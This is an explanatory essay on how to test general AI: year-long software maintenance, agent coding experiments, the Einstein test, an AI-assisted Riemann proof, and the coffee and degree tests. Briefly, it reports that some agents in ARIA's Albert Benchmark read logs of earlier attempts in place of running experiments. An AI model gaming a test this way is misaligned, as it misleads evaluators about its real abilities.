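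A year without a disaster on one service is weak evidence that disasters are rare. If they happened at random three times a year on average, a year would still have a 5 per cent chance of passing without one (e⁻³ ≈ 0.05). Twenty services that all went a year without a disaster would be much better evidence. By the same calculation, they would rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, an average of more than about one disaster per service every seven years.

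### How much help "unaided" allows

The result depends heavily on what people may do during the year.

| Rule | What people may do | What is left to the system |
|---|---|---|
| No help | Use the service | Finding faults from its own monitoring, and choosing, making and releasing every change |
| Bug reports only | Also report faults and ask for features | Interpreting the reports, and choosing, making and releasing every change |
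| Human approval | Also read each release and reject it | Proposing changes and correcting rejected ones |

Allowing bug reports is the fairest rule, because human maintainers also depend on customers to tell them what is wrong. If a human must approve the system's changes, the test measures the system and its reviewer together, and a good reviewer could make up for a mediocre system's mistakes.

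People can also help before the year begins, by writing tests for the agent or tuning its harness to this service. They can help afterwards by publishing one successful run and leaving out nine failed ones. The organisers could deal with this by freezing the harness on the first day and registering every attempt in advance. They would still need an emergency switch, since the clinics hold patients' details. If they used it, the run should count as a failure.

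### How failures accumulate over 1,000 changes

A perfect record is very hard to keep for a year. If each change has the same independent probability *q* of harming customers, the chance of making *n* changes without harm is

(1 − *q*)ⁿ

If an agent makes 1,000 changes in a year, about four per working day, and each is safe with probability 99.9 per cent, its chance of making no harmful change all year is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. For a 95 per cent chance, no more than about one change in 20,000 could be harmful. Real changes are not independent, and the SWE-Maintain results suggest that unrepaired faults make later failures more likely.

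If a person reviews the same agent's changes and stops 80 per cent of the harmful ones, its chance of a harmless year rises from 37 to 82 per cent. A second AI model could do some of this review without breaking the rule against human help. After studying past incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot's website, Anthropic estimated that automatic review by Claude could have stopped about a third of the bugs responsible. Stopping a third of the harmful changes would raise the agent's chance to 51 per cent.

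However, customers care more about how long faults last than about how many an agent causes. If a careful agent makes one harmful change halfway through the year and never notices, customers live with the fault for about 180 days. If a less careful agent makes ten harmful changes but repairs each one after a day, the total is ten days. Assuming all the faults are equally serious, the less careful agent does about one-eighteenth as much harm.

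An agent can only repair the faults it finds, and some are much easier to find than others. *AI Agents and Prompt Engineering in Econometric Coding* (Galiani, López and Sosa, 2026) compared agents with chatbots at writing code for economic statistics. Using an agent instead of a chatbot removed almost all the loud failures, in which the code did not run or did not return every result, but only about half of the silent ones, in which the code ran but returned a wrong value. If the less careful agent in the example overlooked two of its ten faults for 180 days each, its total would rise from 10 days to 368.

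Some damage, such as the loss of customers' records, cannot be repaired. If one change in 10,000 causes such a loss, an agent that makes 1,000 changes has about a 10 per cent chance of causing at least one. A good maintainer would reduce this risk by keeping backups and releasing each change to a few customers before the rest. A sensible pass criterion would therefore tolerate brief faults but strictly limit permanent losses.

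### What agents have built in long unattended runs

The best-known long experiments gave agents a large project to build, with no customers depending on the result. In January 2026 Cursor announced that its agents had built a web browser from scratch. Lin describes in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* how planning agents divided up the work, worker agents did it, and a judging agent decided whether to continue. The agents ran for close to a week and wrote over a million lines of code.

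At the peak, about 2,000 agents worked at once. Lin told the programmer Simon Willison in an interview that nobody could steer them during a run, only stop it. The browser could display Wikipedia and CNN, if a little slowly, according to Willison (2026), in *Wilson Lin on FastRender*. But it could not run JavaScript, the language that makes web pages interactive, because one agent had switched that part off while others were still building it. Lin had never meant the browser for public use, and another Cursor engineer told Goldman (2026), in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*, that he "wouldn't download it and delete Chrome today".

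Before the agents started, Lin's team chose the project, supplied the official specifications for the web, and settled on a division into planners and workers after simpler arrangements had failed. The team also let agents introduce small errors, because requiring every change to be perfect would have held up all the others. Agents usually fixed these errors within a few commits, and Lin described the result as "a stable rate of errors". A maintainer needs the same stability, since faults pile up only if they arrive faster than somebody repairs them.

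Days later, a programmer who goes by embedding-shapes built a basic browser with a single agent. Willison (2026) reported that it took three days and 20,000 lines of code, compared with about 1.6 million lines for Cursor's browser. Cursor's browser was more ambitious, but the contrast shows why a year-long test should not measure completed work in lines of code.

Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a similar experiment at Anthropic in early 2026. In two weeks, sixteen agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a processor can carry out. It was 100,000 lines long and cost just under $20,000 to produce. At that rate, a year's work would cost about $520,000. The compiler could build the core of the Linux operating system for three kinds of processor, and it passed 99 per cent of the tests in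 most standard suites. However, it relied on GCC, an established compiler, for one step on ordinary PC processors, and the programs it produced ran slowly.

The agents wrote the compiler, while Carlini worked mostly on the tests and feedback that guided them. At one point all 16 agents got stuck on the same bug in Linux and kept overwriting one another's repairs. Carlini wrote a new test that compiled most of the Linux files with GCC and only the rest with the agents' compiler. If Linux then failed to run, the fault had to involve the files compiled by the agents' compiler, so each agent could work on a different part. Later, new features began to break old ones, and Carlini added automatic checks to block such changes. Under a strict rule, either intervention would have ended an unaided run. Even with the checks, new features and repairs frequently broke working code, and Carlini judged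 that the project had nearly reached the limits of the model's abilities.

Both projects used models that companies have since replaced, so current agents could probably do better. Cursor also had agents try something closer to maintenance, replacing one web toolkit with another throughout its own product. Over more than three weeks, the agents added 266,000 lines and removed 193,000. The new version passed the company's automatic checks, but Lin wrote that it still needed careful review.

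### Where people remain in charge of live software

Agents now write much of the code in some live products, but people still supervise the work. Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026, according to a stock-market filing described in Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. In the third quarter, the company added more than 45 times as much code per engineer each day as in 2024. Its engineers increasingly direct and review Claude's work instead of writing code line by line.

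The 90 per cent figure does not measure unaided work. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that the filing does not define a contribution or give the share of code that reached users without human edits. The figure also depends on which code is counted. The Decoder reported that Anthropic, earlier in 2026, had put Claude's share of its production code at over 80 per cent, and at over 90 per cent with scripts and experimental code included.

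Companies may also keep people involved for safety, even where a model could manage without them. Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic does not expect that it can safely let Claude build successive generations of frontier models without meaningful human oversight. Building a new AI model is far riskier than maintaining a booking service, but the example shows that a lack of unaided runs does not prove agents would fail at them.

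Human review has become a bottleneck. In an October 2026 study, Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard University compared more than 700 software companies before and after they adopted coding agents. The companies produced 30 per cent more lines of code but did not finish significantly more software, according to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*. The average time to review and merge a change rose from 7.03 to 10.48 days. The share of changes that reviewers sent back for correction almost doubled, according to Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software* (2026). AI took part in reviewing only 10.8 per cent of changes.

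The rise in corrections suggests that much of the code needed checking, rather than that reviewers were merely slow to approve good code, and that more faults would have reached customers without them. The data end in March 2026, however, and newer models may need less correction.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, also found that much of the gain from AI disappears before software reaches users. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. If it were zero, more AI effort would be useless unless human effort rose in proportion, so 0.25 means AI is still a poor replacement for people in some parts of the process. In four large app marketplaces, they found moderately more new apps but no increase in total use.

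Agents have begun to help run live systems as well as write code for them. Anthropic describes Claude tracing a crash in running jobs to an obscure debugging setting in about two hours, a task that would normally have taken a person two or three days. At the monitoring company Datadog, an agent checks proposed changes for faults that could cause an outage, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. These agents do part of a maintainer's job, and neither has sole charge of a product. HumanLayer, whose own attempt at unattended maintenance failed, argues that software factories that run without people will have to wait until agents are much better at checking their work.

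### A bet on rewriting C as Rust

A smaller software task already has a written pass criterion. Ren and Khoja (2025), in *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)*, put an 80 per cent probability on an AI system rewriting a major open-source program from C into Rust by the end of 2028. They offer it as one of many concrete predictions that others can dispute, and do not call it a test of general AI. C allows a program to read or overwrite memory that it should not touch, which causes many security flaws. Rust's compiler normally rejects such mistakes. The prediction comes true if:

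- An AI system completely rewrites a large, well-established C project of more than 500,000 lines in Rust.
- The new version passes all of the project's existing automatic tests.
- After several months, the open-source community mostly agrees that the program still does substantially what it did before.

Requiring both tests and a period of use is sensible. The tests are quick and objective, and users may find faults that the tests miss. But the community's verdict could be hard to establish. Some programmers might reject the new version because they dislike Rust or AI, and if hardly anyone tries it, a lack of complaints would be weak evidence that it works. Ren and Khoja also do not limit how much people may help.

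The terms do not guarantee better security either, which is the reason for the rewrite. Rust lets programmers mark sections of code as "unsafe", which allows operations whose safety the compiler cannot check. A conventional program called C2Rust already translates C into Rust that is mostly marked unsafe. An AI system could do something similar, pass every test and leave most of the old security flaws in place.

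Somebody settling a bet could remove most of this uncertainty by naming the project in advance, limiting the amount of unsafe code and banning human edits. At least 20 organisations that already use the C version could then run the Rust version for six months, and it would pass if two-thirds of them reported no serious loss of function. The judges could also give both versions millions of identical inputs and compare the outputs.

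A rewrite can be checked against the old program, which supplies a correct answer for nearly every input. This makes it easier to judge than a year of maintenance, and probably easier to do. Chris Lattner, who created the programming language Swift, reviewed Anthropic's C compiler in February 2026. He concluded that AI is taking over rewriting and translation while design and stewardship become more important, according to Willison (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*. A successful rewrite would show great skill and persistence, but the system would not have had to decide what the program should do.

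### Whether a pass would show general intelligence

Bill Chen, an engineer at OpenAI, told Goldman that the length of the tasks an AI can finish on its own, without losing track of what it is doing, is a "very good indicator" of its intelligence and generality. The claim has some merit, because maintaining a codebase for a year calls for much more than writing code.

But software gives an agent unusually good feedback. A compiler rejects many errors within seconds, tests catch others, and an agent can usually undo a change and try again. The long experiments depended on this feedback. Carlini warned that the automatic checks had to be nearly perfect, or Claude would solve the wrong problem. Browser developers already have large test suites that check whether a browser follows web standards, and Willison called these "the cheat code" for building one. By contrast, a teacher cannot undo a lesson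 and try it again on the same class, and a manager may wait years to learn whether a hire was right. A system that is excellent at work with fast, reliable feedback could therefore still be poor at work without it.

A year of good maintenance would not prove that the system can learn as an employee does. Each of Carlini's agents began its session with no memory of earlier work and relied on notes in the project's files. Cursor's agents also had to be restarted periodically to stop them drifting off course. Such a system might get through the year by starting thousands of new sessions. Hendrycks and colleagues expected such workarounds to fail on tasks that need weeks of accumulated context, but good notes might keep them working much longer.

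The best evidence of generality would come from the parts of the job where automatic feedback is weakest, such as working out whether dentists will like a redesigned calendar or which of their requests to refuse. A system that made such decisions well for a year would have shown judgement that a test suite cannot measure. If people made those decisions for it, a pass would mainly show that it was a very good programmer.

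## Making discoveries: the Einstein test and open mathematical problems

Scientists have to decide which questions are worth asking, and they can't automatically check whether they chose well. Demis Hassabis designed his test of general AI around that kind of judgement. In April 2025, when he still ran Google DeepMind, he told Perrigo (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, that his test was whether an AI could have discovered general relativity knowing only what Einstein knew "in the 1900s". He expected AI to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems soon. These seven famous mathematical questions each carry a $1 million reward. But he doubted that AI could pose conjectures as interesting as those.

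### Special relativity from 1901, or general relativity from 1911

Hassabis has since described the test in two ways. In the first, which he gave at the All-In Summit in September 2025, a system with only the knowledge of 1901 has to arrive at special relativity, which Einstein published in 1905 (The Singju Post, *AI, Creativity, and a Golden Age of Science*, 2025). In the second, the knowledge stops at 1911 and the system has to arrive at general relativity. This version seems to come from a February 2026 talk in Bangalore, which IISc's *Fireside Chat* (2026) covers. Both versions were still circulating in October 2026, when the Wall Street Journal profiled Hassabis. Exame (2026), drawing on the profile, gave 1901 and Einstein's discoveries of 1905, while Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, gave 1911 and general relativity.

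The 1901 version starts from a contradiction physicists already knew about. In Newton's mechanics speeds add up, so a ball thrown forwards on a train moves faster past the platform than past the passengers. But Maxwell's equations for electricity and magnetism give light a single fixed speed. Physicists took this to be its speed through an invisible medium called the ether, but in 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley failed to detect the Earth moving through it. According to Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science*, Hendrik Lorentz proposed that objects shrink as they move through the ether, which would hide the Earth's motion.

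Einstein instead assumed that the laws of physics are the same for all observers in steady motion, and that all of them measure the same speed of light. Huxiu's *给 AI 一个 1901 年的世界，它能发明相对论吗？* (2026) stresses that this meant giving up absolute time, which other physicists had treated as a fact rather than an assumption they could question.

After that step the mathematics is short. Imagine a clock in which a flash of light bounces between two mirrors a distance L apart. For someone travelling with the clock, each round trip takes t = 2L/c, where c is the speed of light. Someone who sees the clock pass sideways at speed v sees the light follow a longer, slanted path. It still travels at c, so the round trip takes a longer time, T. By Pythagoras' theorem,

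(cT/2)² = L² + (vT/2)², so T = t / √(1 − v²/c²)

At 60 per cent of the speed of light, each tick takes 1.25 times as long.

General relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915, describes gravity as the curvature of space and time. Text from before the end of 1911 would contain much of his preparation for it, including special relativity, his idea that a person in free fall feels no gravity, and an early prediction that gravity bends starlight. The system would still have to realise that gravity is curvature and find the equations that relate curvature to matter. Those steps took Einstein four more years, with help from the mathematician Marcel Grossmann.

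The 1911 version therefore gives the system more of the physical ideas and leaves it more of the mathematics to work out. AI has improved especially fast at mathematics, so this version could be easier for a machine even though general relativity was harder for Einstein. The April 2025 wording may be the hardest, because if "the 1900s" means the years before 1905, the system would have to discover both theories.

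### Building a model that has never heard of Einstein

The organisers would need to train a new model only on old text, because an ordinary model has already read thousands of explanations of relativity and telling it to ignore the theory would not work. Several groups have built such models, mostly to study history or to find out how well language models generalise.

In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) compared their own TypewriterLM with four others and a small modern model on multiple-choice school science questions, where guessing scores about 25 per cent. They also measured how many events from before its cutoff each historical model could describe and date correctly. The last column gives this result for each model's best version.

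| Model | Text ends | Parameters | Easy science | Hard science | Events recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% | 34.5% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% | 5.6% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 0.3 billion | 33.9% | 22.9% | 0.2% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.2 billion | 30.3% | 22.0% | 0.0% |
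| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% | |

Modern wording explains part of the gap. When Luo and colleagues rewrote a test of common sense in older prose, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36.2 to 40.0 per cent. But TypewriterLM barely beats guessing on the harder school questions, so it has no realistic chance of discovering relativity.

Other historical models are also small. Ranke-4B comes in versions with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946, trained on 80 billion tokens. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens, 2025) describes GPT-1914, which has 774 million parameters and imitates the prose of its period well but often becomes incoherent. Talkie can do a little more. After seeing a few examples of Python, a language invented decades after its cutoff, it wrote a decoding function for a simple cipher by changing a plus sign in the encoding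 function to a minus.

One project, Machina Mirabilis, has already tried the test on a small scale. According to Berecki's *Ništa od umjetnog Einsteina*, it limited an AI to the knowledge of the early twentieth century and tried unsuccessfully to have it discover relativity and quantum physics. These models are weak, so the failure is little evidence of what a stronger one could do.

A stronger model would need much more old text. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained Talkie on 260 billion tokens and think they can collect well over a trillion from before 1931. They expect that to be enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. But a trillion tokens is only about a fifteenth of what Meta used for Llama 3.1, and a 1911 cutoff would leave less. Scanning errors also make some of the text less useful. With the same computing power, a model trained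 on ordinary machine transcriptions performed only 30 per cent as well as one trained on human transcriptions, though simple cleaning raised this to about 70 per cent.

Very little of the existing text is physics. Papers from the Royal Society make up 0.13 per cent of TypewriterLM's training data. TypewriterLM and Talkie both learned mainly from English text, whereas Einstein and many of the physicists he read wrote in German.

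### How the answer can leak in

Talkie contains information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War, although its training text should end in 1930. Later text can leak in when an old book has a modern introduction or a library record is wrong. Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to multi-volume publications. The records gave only the year each series began, so later volumes were included by mistake.

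Filtering training data by the year a journal was founded would ruin an Einstein test. *Annalen der Physik*, which published Einstein's main papers on both theories of relativity, dates from the eighteenth century, so the filter would let those papers into the training data.

More leaks can enter after the main training, when developers teach a model to follow instructions. Levine and colleagues used Claude to grade Talkie's answers and hold practice conversations with it, and an earlier version of Talkie started to answer in lists, like a modern web page. Luo and colleagues were stricter, accepting a training answer only if all its words came from a historical passage or a short list of words such as "the" and "this". Nobody has yet shown that such strict methods can produce a model that reasons well.

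The organisers could check for leaks by asking the model about other events after the cutoff. Luo and colleagues did this with TypewriterLM and found that it could correctly describe and date at most 0.1 per cent of them. But a model that can recall only a fraction of its training text can pass this check and still have learned a useful hint about curved space.

### Hints in the prompt and rules for partial success

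People can also give away the answer in the way they put the question.

| Prompt | What it gives away |
|---|---|
| "Find an important problem in physics and solve it." | Only the subject |
| "Reconcile Newton's mechanics with Maxwell's equations." | The question |
| "Suppose all observers measure the same speed of light. What follows?" | The question and a crucial assumption |

The last prompt leaves the model mostly algebra to do. Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind makes a similar distinction for general relativity in his position paper *LLMs can't jump* (2026). According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, he thinks a language model could probably derive the theory from Einstein's assumptions but couldn't have come up with them. He argues that AI systems learn by reducing errors, and Einstein had almost no errors to reduce. The one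 known anomaly was a small shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had blamed on an undiscovered planet, and Zahavy argues that an AI would have done the same.

Zahavy is right that data alone would not have led to general relativity, but physicists in 1911 also had a contradiction between theories. In Newton's theory, gravity acts instantly at any distance, which special relativity rules out. A system that looks for inconsistencies could notice this without any new measurement. The test is meant to show whether it would then question the right assumption.

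A fair procedure would fix the prompt in advance and let the system submit only one theory. If it could submit a thousand, a judge who knew the answer might do the most important part of the work by picking out relativity. The system could ask for the results of any experiment that physicists of the time could have carried out.

The theory should also make numerical predictions. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) gives two that general relativity gets right: Mercury's orbit rotates by about 43 extra arcseconds per century, and starlight passing near the Sun bends by twice the Newtonian amount. A theory that predicted both without adjustment should pass, even if its equations looked unfamiliar. One that predicted only half the correct bending, as Einstein did in 1911, would deserve partial credit.

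A system could do good physics and still fail the test. In 1913 the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström published a consistent theory of gravity in which light does not bend, and Einstein took it seriously. A system that produced this theory would have shown much of the ability the test is meant to measure.

### Genius, a single case and judges who know the answer

Elon Musk objected that Einstein was an exceptional genius, so the test defines superintelligence instead of general AI, NewsNowGR reports. Whether he is right depends on the definition of general AI. Hassabis wants a system that can do everything a human mind can do, which includes what Einstein did. But if general AI only has to match most people at most tasks, it could easily fail the test, as almost everyone would. Musk is therefore right that a failure would not show much. His objection matters less if a system passes, which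 would be impressive under any definition, although the system might be good at physics and little else.

Another problem is that the test relies on a single discovery. One success might be luck, and one failure proves little, since hundreds of able physicists had the same information as Einstein and did not find general relativity. The organisers could run the system many times and add other discoveries. Levine and colleagues suggest inventions made after Talkie's cutoff, including the helicopter, the photocopying process and Turing's theoretical computer. Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, had already proposed in 2025 testing a model on a recent discovery that it cannot yet know about.

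The Albert Benchmark from ARIA (2026), the British research funder, uses simulated worlds instead of historical discoveries. Agents have to work out each world's hidden rules by experiment. The benchmark can supply as many cases as needed, and no book contains the answers. In early runs, though, some agents tried to read the logs of previous attempts instead of doing the experiments. The worlds also come with a clear goal, so an agent does not have to find its own question.

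Judges who know the answer might recognise relativity in a vague remark that a physicist of 1911 would have ignored. Requiring the machine to commit to numerical predictions would prevent most of this. The judges could also assess its theory alongside rivals such as Nordström's without knowing which one came from the machine. Hindsight also helps, because the judges already have the observations needed to tell a right theory from a wrong one. Physicists in 1915 had to wait until the solar eclipse of 1919 to test the bending of light.

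### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Unsolved mathematical problems avoid the difficulties with dated text, because there is no existing answer to leak. By late 2026 AI had solved several important ones. The best known is the Riemann hypothesis, which the mathematician Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved in November with the company's model Claude.

The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which for numbers s greater than 1 is the sum

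ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians extend this function to complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that wherever the function equals zero, apart from some well-understood cases, the real part of s is exactly one half. These zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The standard estimate of the number of primes below a million is about 130 higher than the true count of 78,498. If the hypothesis is true, the error stays roughly within the square root of the upper limit, which is 1,000 when the limit is a million. Computers had checked trillions of zeros, but a proof has to cover all of them.

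According to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), Alpöge began serious work on the problem on 6 October and tried several approaches. On 15 November he and Claude made the breakthrough by combining several known methods. A day later they had also proved the generalised hypothesis, which covers many related functions.

Alpöge and Claude started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof, which settled a related question in an easier area of mathematics. Stepanov used a technique from calculus that does not work for whole numbers. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge replaced it with a chain of mathematical transformations, and that Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Claude suggested a length of the square root of X, a quantity in the argument, according to IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?*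 (2026).

Alpöge chose the problem and steered the search, and Claude developed many of the arguments. Alpöge wrote that near the end Claude "far outpaced me". He admits that he is not yet expert in some of the mathematics Claude used, and that his summary of it "might make zero sense". We have only his account of who did what, but given these admissions, he is unlikely to be exaggerating Claude's share.

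### How a computer settled whether the proof was correct

A written version of the proof was more than 250,000 pages long, so Alpöge released it as a formal proof instead, in a language called Lean. In a formal proof, a computer checks that each step follows from the ones before it. To prove that two even numbers have an even sum, for example, one writes the numbers as 2a and 2b, and their sum as 2(a + b). Alpöge's Lean proof had 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files.

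Lean cannot check whether the statement at the top of a file is the famous problem. If somebody defined the zeta function so that it never equals zero, the "Riemann hypothesis" would be easy to prove, but the proof would be worthless. Head Topics and Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how the checkers dealt with this and other risks.

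| Possible flaw | How people checked |
|---|---|
| A step does not follow | They ran the proof through Lean's kernel, the small program that applies the rules of logic |
| The file proves something else | They confirmed that it uses the definition of the hypothesis in Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics |
| The proof assumes its own conclusion | They found only Lean's three standard axioms |
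| The kernel has a bug | They used several independent checkers, two of which have formal proofs that they cannot accept a wrong proof |
| Code in the files interferes with the check | They ran the checkers on an export that could not execute code |

One independent checker took about three minutes and another about 28. On 21 November, a day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the statement and the proof were correct. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors.

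This makes formal proof an unusually good pass criterion. Judges do not have to understand the argument or decide whether it is elegant or convincing. The exact wording of a bet on such a result still matters. The Clay Mathematics Institute will consider paying its prize only after a proof has been published, at least two years have passed and mathematicians have generally accepted it. A bet that required the prize would therefore still be open, although one that required a correct Lean proof would have been settled within a day.

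A formal proof also does not show who found it. If the question is what Claude can do alone, Alpöge's choice of problem and approach counts as help, just as an engineer's advice would in a test of maintaining a codebase unaided for a year.

### How often AI solves open problems

OpenAI's results from October 2026 are a better guide than one spectacular proof to how often such attempts succeed. On 6 October it posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematical problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. It therefore made at least some progress on about 9 per cent of them.

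The share it solved completely must be lower, because the 372 include partial results. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error. About 45 per cent of the papers came with proof code that a computer could check, according to the Xena Project, which promotes formal proof among mathematicians.

Even so, 9 per cent is a remarkable rate for problems that mathematicians had left open, especially with so little guidance. A single mathematician might spend years on one of them. But someone who saw only the 372 successes would not know that the model made no reported progress on about 3,600 others.

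### Choosing a question and forming a physical theory

These proofs leave no reasonable doubt that AI can do original mathematics at the highest level. Hassabis had said in advance that this would not be enough, and early in 2026 he repeated that AI would have to produce groundbreaking conjectures of its own, not just solve an equation or a conjecture, according to heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO*. People supplied the questions in this work, since Riemann posed his in 1859 and people chose the 4,000 problems that OpenAI used.

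Solving and posing problems overlap more than this suggests. A long proof depends on finding intermediate statements worth proving, and Claude seems to have done some of that. But those statements had a fixed purpose, and nobody had to decide whether it was a good one. Judges could test an AI's ability to pose good problems by mixing its conjectures with new ones from mathematicians and asking experts to rank them without knowing the source. It would take years to find out whether the experts had ranked them well.

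In physics, an OpenAI model solved 49 of 50 unpublished problems, and in some cases its answers exposed mistakes in the experts' solutions, according to Sky News Arabia's *هل يحقق الذكاء الاصطناعي اختراقا في الفيزياء؟*. The physicist Suvrat Raju thinks models still lack the taste to choose a question worth studying. John Sous of Yale expects AI to do extremely well on any well-defined problem, as The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* reports. But he thinks interesting physics begins earlier, when someone meets a confusing phenomenon and builds a model to explain it.

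AI has started to help with that part too. In November 2026 the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran published an 83-page theory of quantum gravity that he had developed with GPT-6 Astra. The theory describes gravity in empty space and recovers Einstein's equations at low energies, according to IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026). The physicist Jonathan Oppenheim pointed out problems that the AI had introduced, and the mathematician Peter Woit called the work a "publicity stunt". Because Chandrasekaran worked closely with the model, even a correct theory would not show what the model could do alone.

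Physicists have no equivalent of Lean's kernel for checking their results. Sky News Arabia describes an experiment in which ChatGPT and Claude chose a topic in high-energy physics and drafted a paper within hours, but people needed weeks to check it. Even a flawless calculation can describe a universe other than ours, as Science 2.0 points out, so a new theory also has to match observations.

This limits the most natural extension of the Einstein test, in which a system would receive everything physicists know today and try to produce the next great theory. The answer could not leak into the training data, and nobody would have to train a model on old books. But physicists already have several candidate theories of quantum gravity and no experiment that can distinguish between them. If a system produced the right theory, confirming it could take decades.

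## Doing ordinary jobs and household tasks: from the coffee test to earning a million dollars

Several people have proposed testing AI on everyday work, where a customer or an employer can soon judge the result. A person can tell within minutes whether a robot has made a drinkable cup of coffee, while a new theory of gravity could take decades to confirm.

| Test | What the system has to do | What it adds |
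|---|---|---|
| Coffee test | Make coffee in a stranger's home | Physical skill in an unfamiliar place |
| Robot student test | Take university classes and earn a degree | Learning over years |
| Employment test | Do the jobs that people do for pay | Breadth across occupations |
| Modern Turing test | Turn $100,000 into $1 million by selling a product online | Dealing with a market |
| Turing-AGI test | Do several days of remote work that a judge has designed | Tasks unknown in advance |

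### Making coffee in a stranger's kitchen

The coffee test is based on a prediction by the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. According to MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013), he said in a PC World interview in July 2007 that no robot would ever make coffee in a house it had not seen before. Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) turned this prediction into a test of general AI in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, because they thought the task demanding enough to serve as a Turing test for AI with a body. In 2022, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus extended the idea to working as a cook in any kitchen.

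In the version of the coffee test by Adams and colleagues, the robot starts outside an ordinary house or flat. The householder has agreed to take part but has no connection with the robot's makers and no special knowledge of robotics. The robot has to knock, explain itself and wait to be invited in. It must then find the kitchen, the coffee and the equipment, make the coffee to the householder's taste, and serve it in another room. It may ask questions, but nobody may help it physically.

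Robotics researchers usually define a task in advance and prepare the room for it. In a stranger's kitchen, the robot has to find problems, such as a lack of filter papers, as well as solve them. Adams and colleagues think this makes cheating extremely difficult. A manufacturer could store the manual for every coffee machine, but it could not program the movements for every combination of kitchen, tin and cup. The only economical approach would be to build a robot that learns, which could then learn other chores too. Adams and colleagues expect that a ten-year-old could pass the test in most homes after a week's practice.

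The history of self-driving cars gives reason to doubt this argument. MIRI, a research institute that studies risks from advanced AI, points out that a researcher in the 1960s might have considered a car as capable as Google's to be a sign of general AI. Google made the problem easier by mapping roads in great detail beforehand. A company could similarly train a robot in tens of thousands of kitchens until it could make coffee almost anywhere, but the robot still couldn't mend a shirt. Narrow robots have already managed a similar household task. In 2013, MIT's IkeaBot, a team of robots, assembled an IKEA table in ten minutes after working out the order of the steps from the shapes of the parts.

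Robots have also done parts of the coffee test. In January 2024 the humanoid Figure 01 learned to operate a Keurig machine, which uses ready-made capsules, by watching videos of people doing it. In 2025 researchers at the University of Edinburgh described a robotic arm that follows spoken instructions, examines its surroundings and makes coffee while adjusting to unexpected obstacles. But learning to use one machine from demonstrations is much easier than working out how to use an unfamiliar one in a stranger's home, and a robotic arm cannot enter the home by itself.

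A robot may also fail because of its hands, dropping the cup even if it understands the kitchen perfectly. According to Moravec's paradox, which dates from 1988, tasks that people find easy are often hard for machines, and vice versa. Mitchell told Scientific American that as robots kept struggling with objects, common definitions of general AI stopped including physical tasks and came to cover what a person can do at a computer with an internet connection.

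To find out whether a robot's failures come from its AI or its hardware, evaluators could have a person steer the same robot from another room, seeing only what its cameras show. Suppose the AI makes coffee in 40 homes out of 100. If the person manages 90, the hardware is good enough and the AI is the main problem. If the person manages only 45, most of the failures probably come from the hardware.

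Adams and colleagues do not say how many homes a robot must succeed in, so the test also needs a pass mark. A robot that succeeded in 20 homes out of 20 might still fail in up to about 14 per cent of all homes, at 95 per cent confidence.

### Earning a degree

Making coffee takes minutes, so the coffee test shows little about whether a system can build up knowledge over a long time. In 2012 Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term AGI, suggested a test that would show this. He said he would accept that someone had created general AI when a robot could enrol at a human university, take classes the same way people do, and get its degree.

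A language model has already read the textbooks, so it might pass many of the final exams on its first day, and a degree would then show what it remembered from training. The bar exam has the same problem. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist writing for the OECD, explains that human tests assume that everyone taking them shares the basic features of human intelligence. A university can assume that a student who passes the third year can learn, because no student arrives already knowing the whole course.

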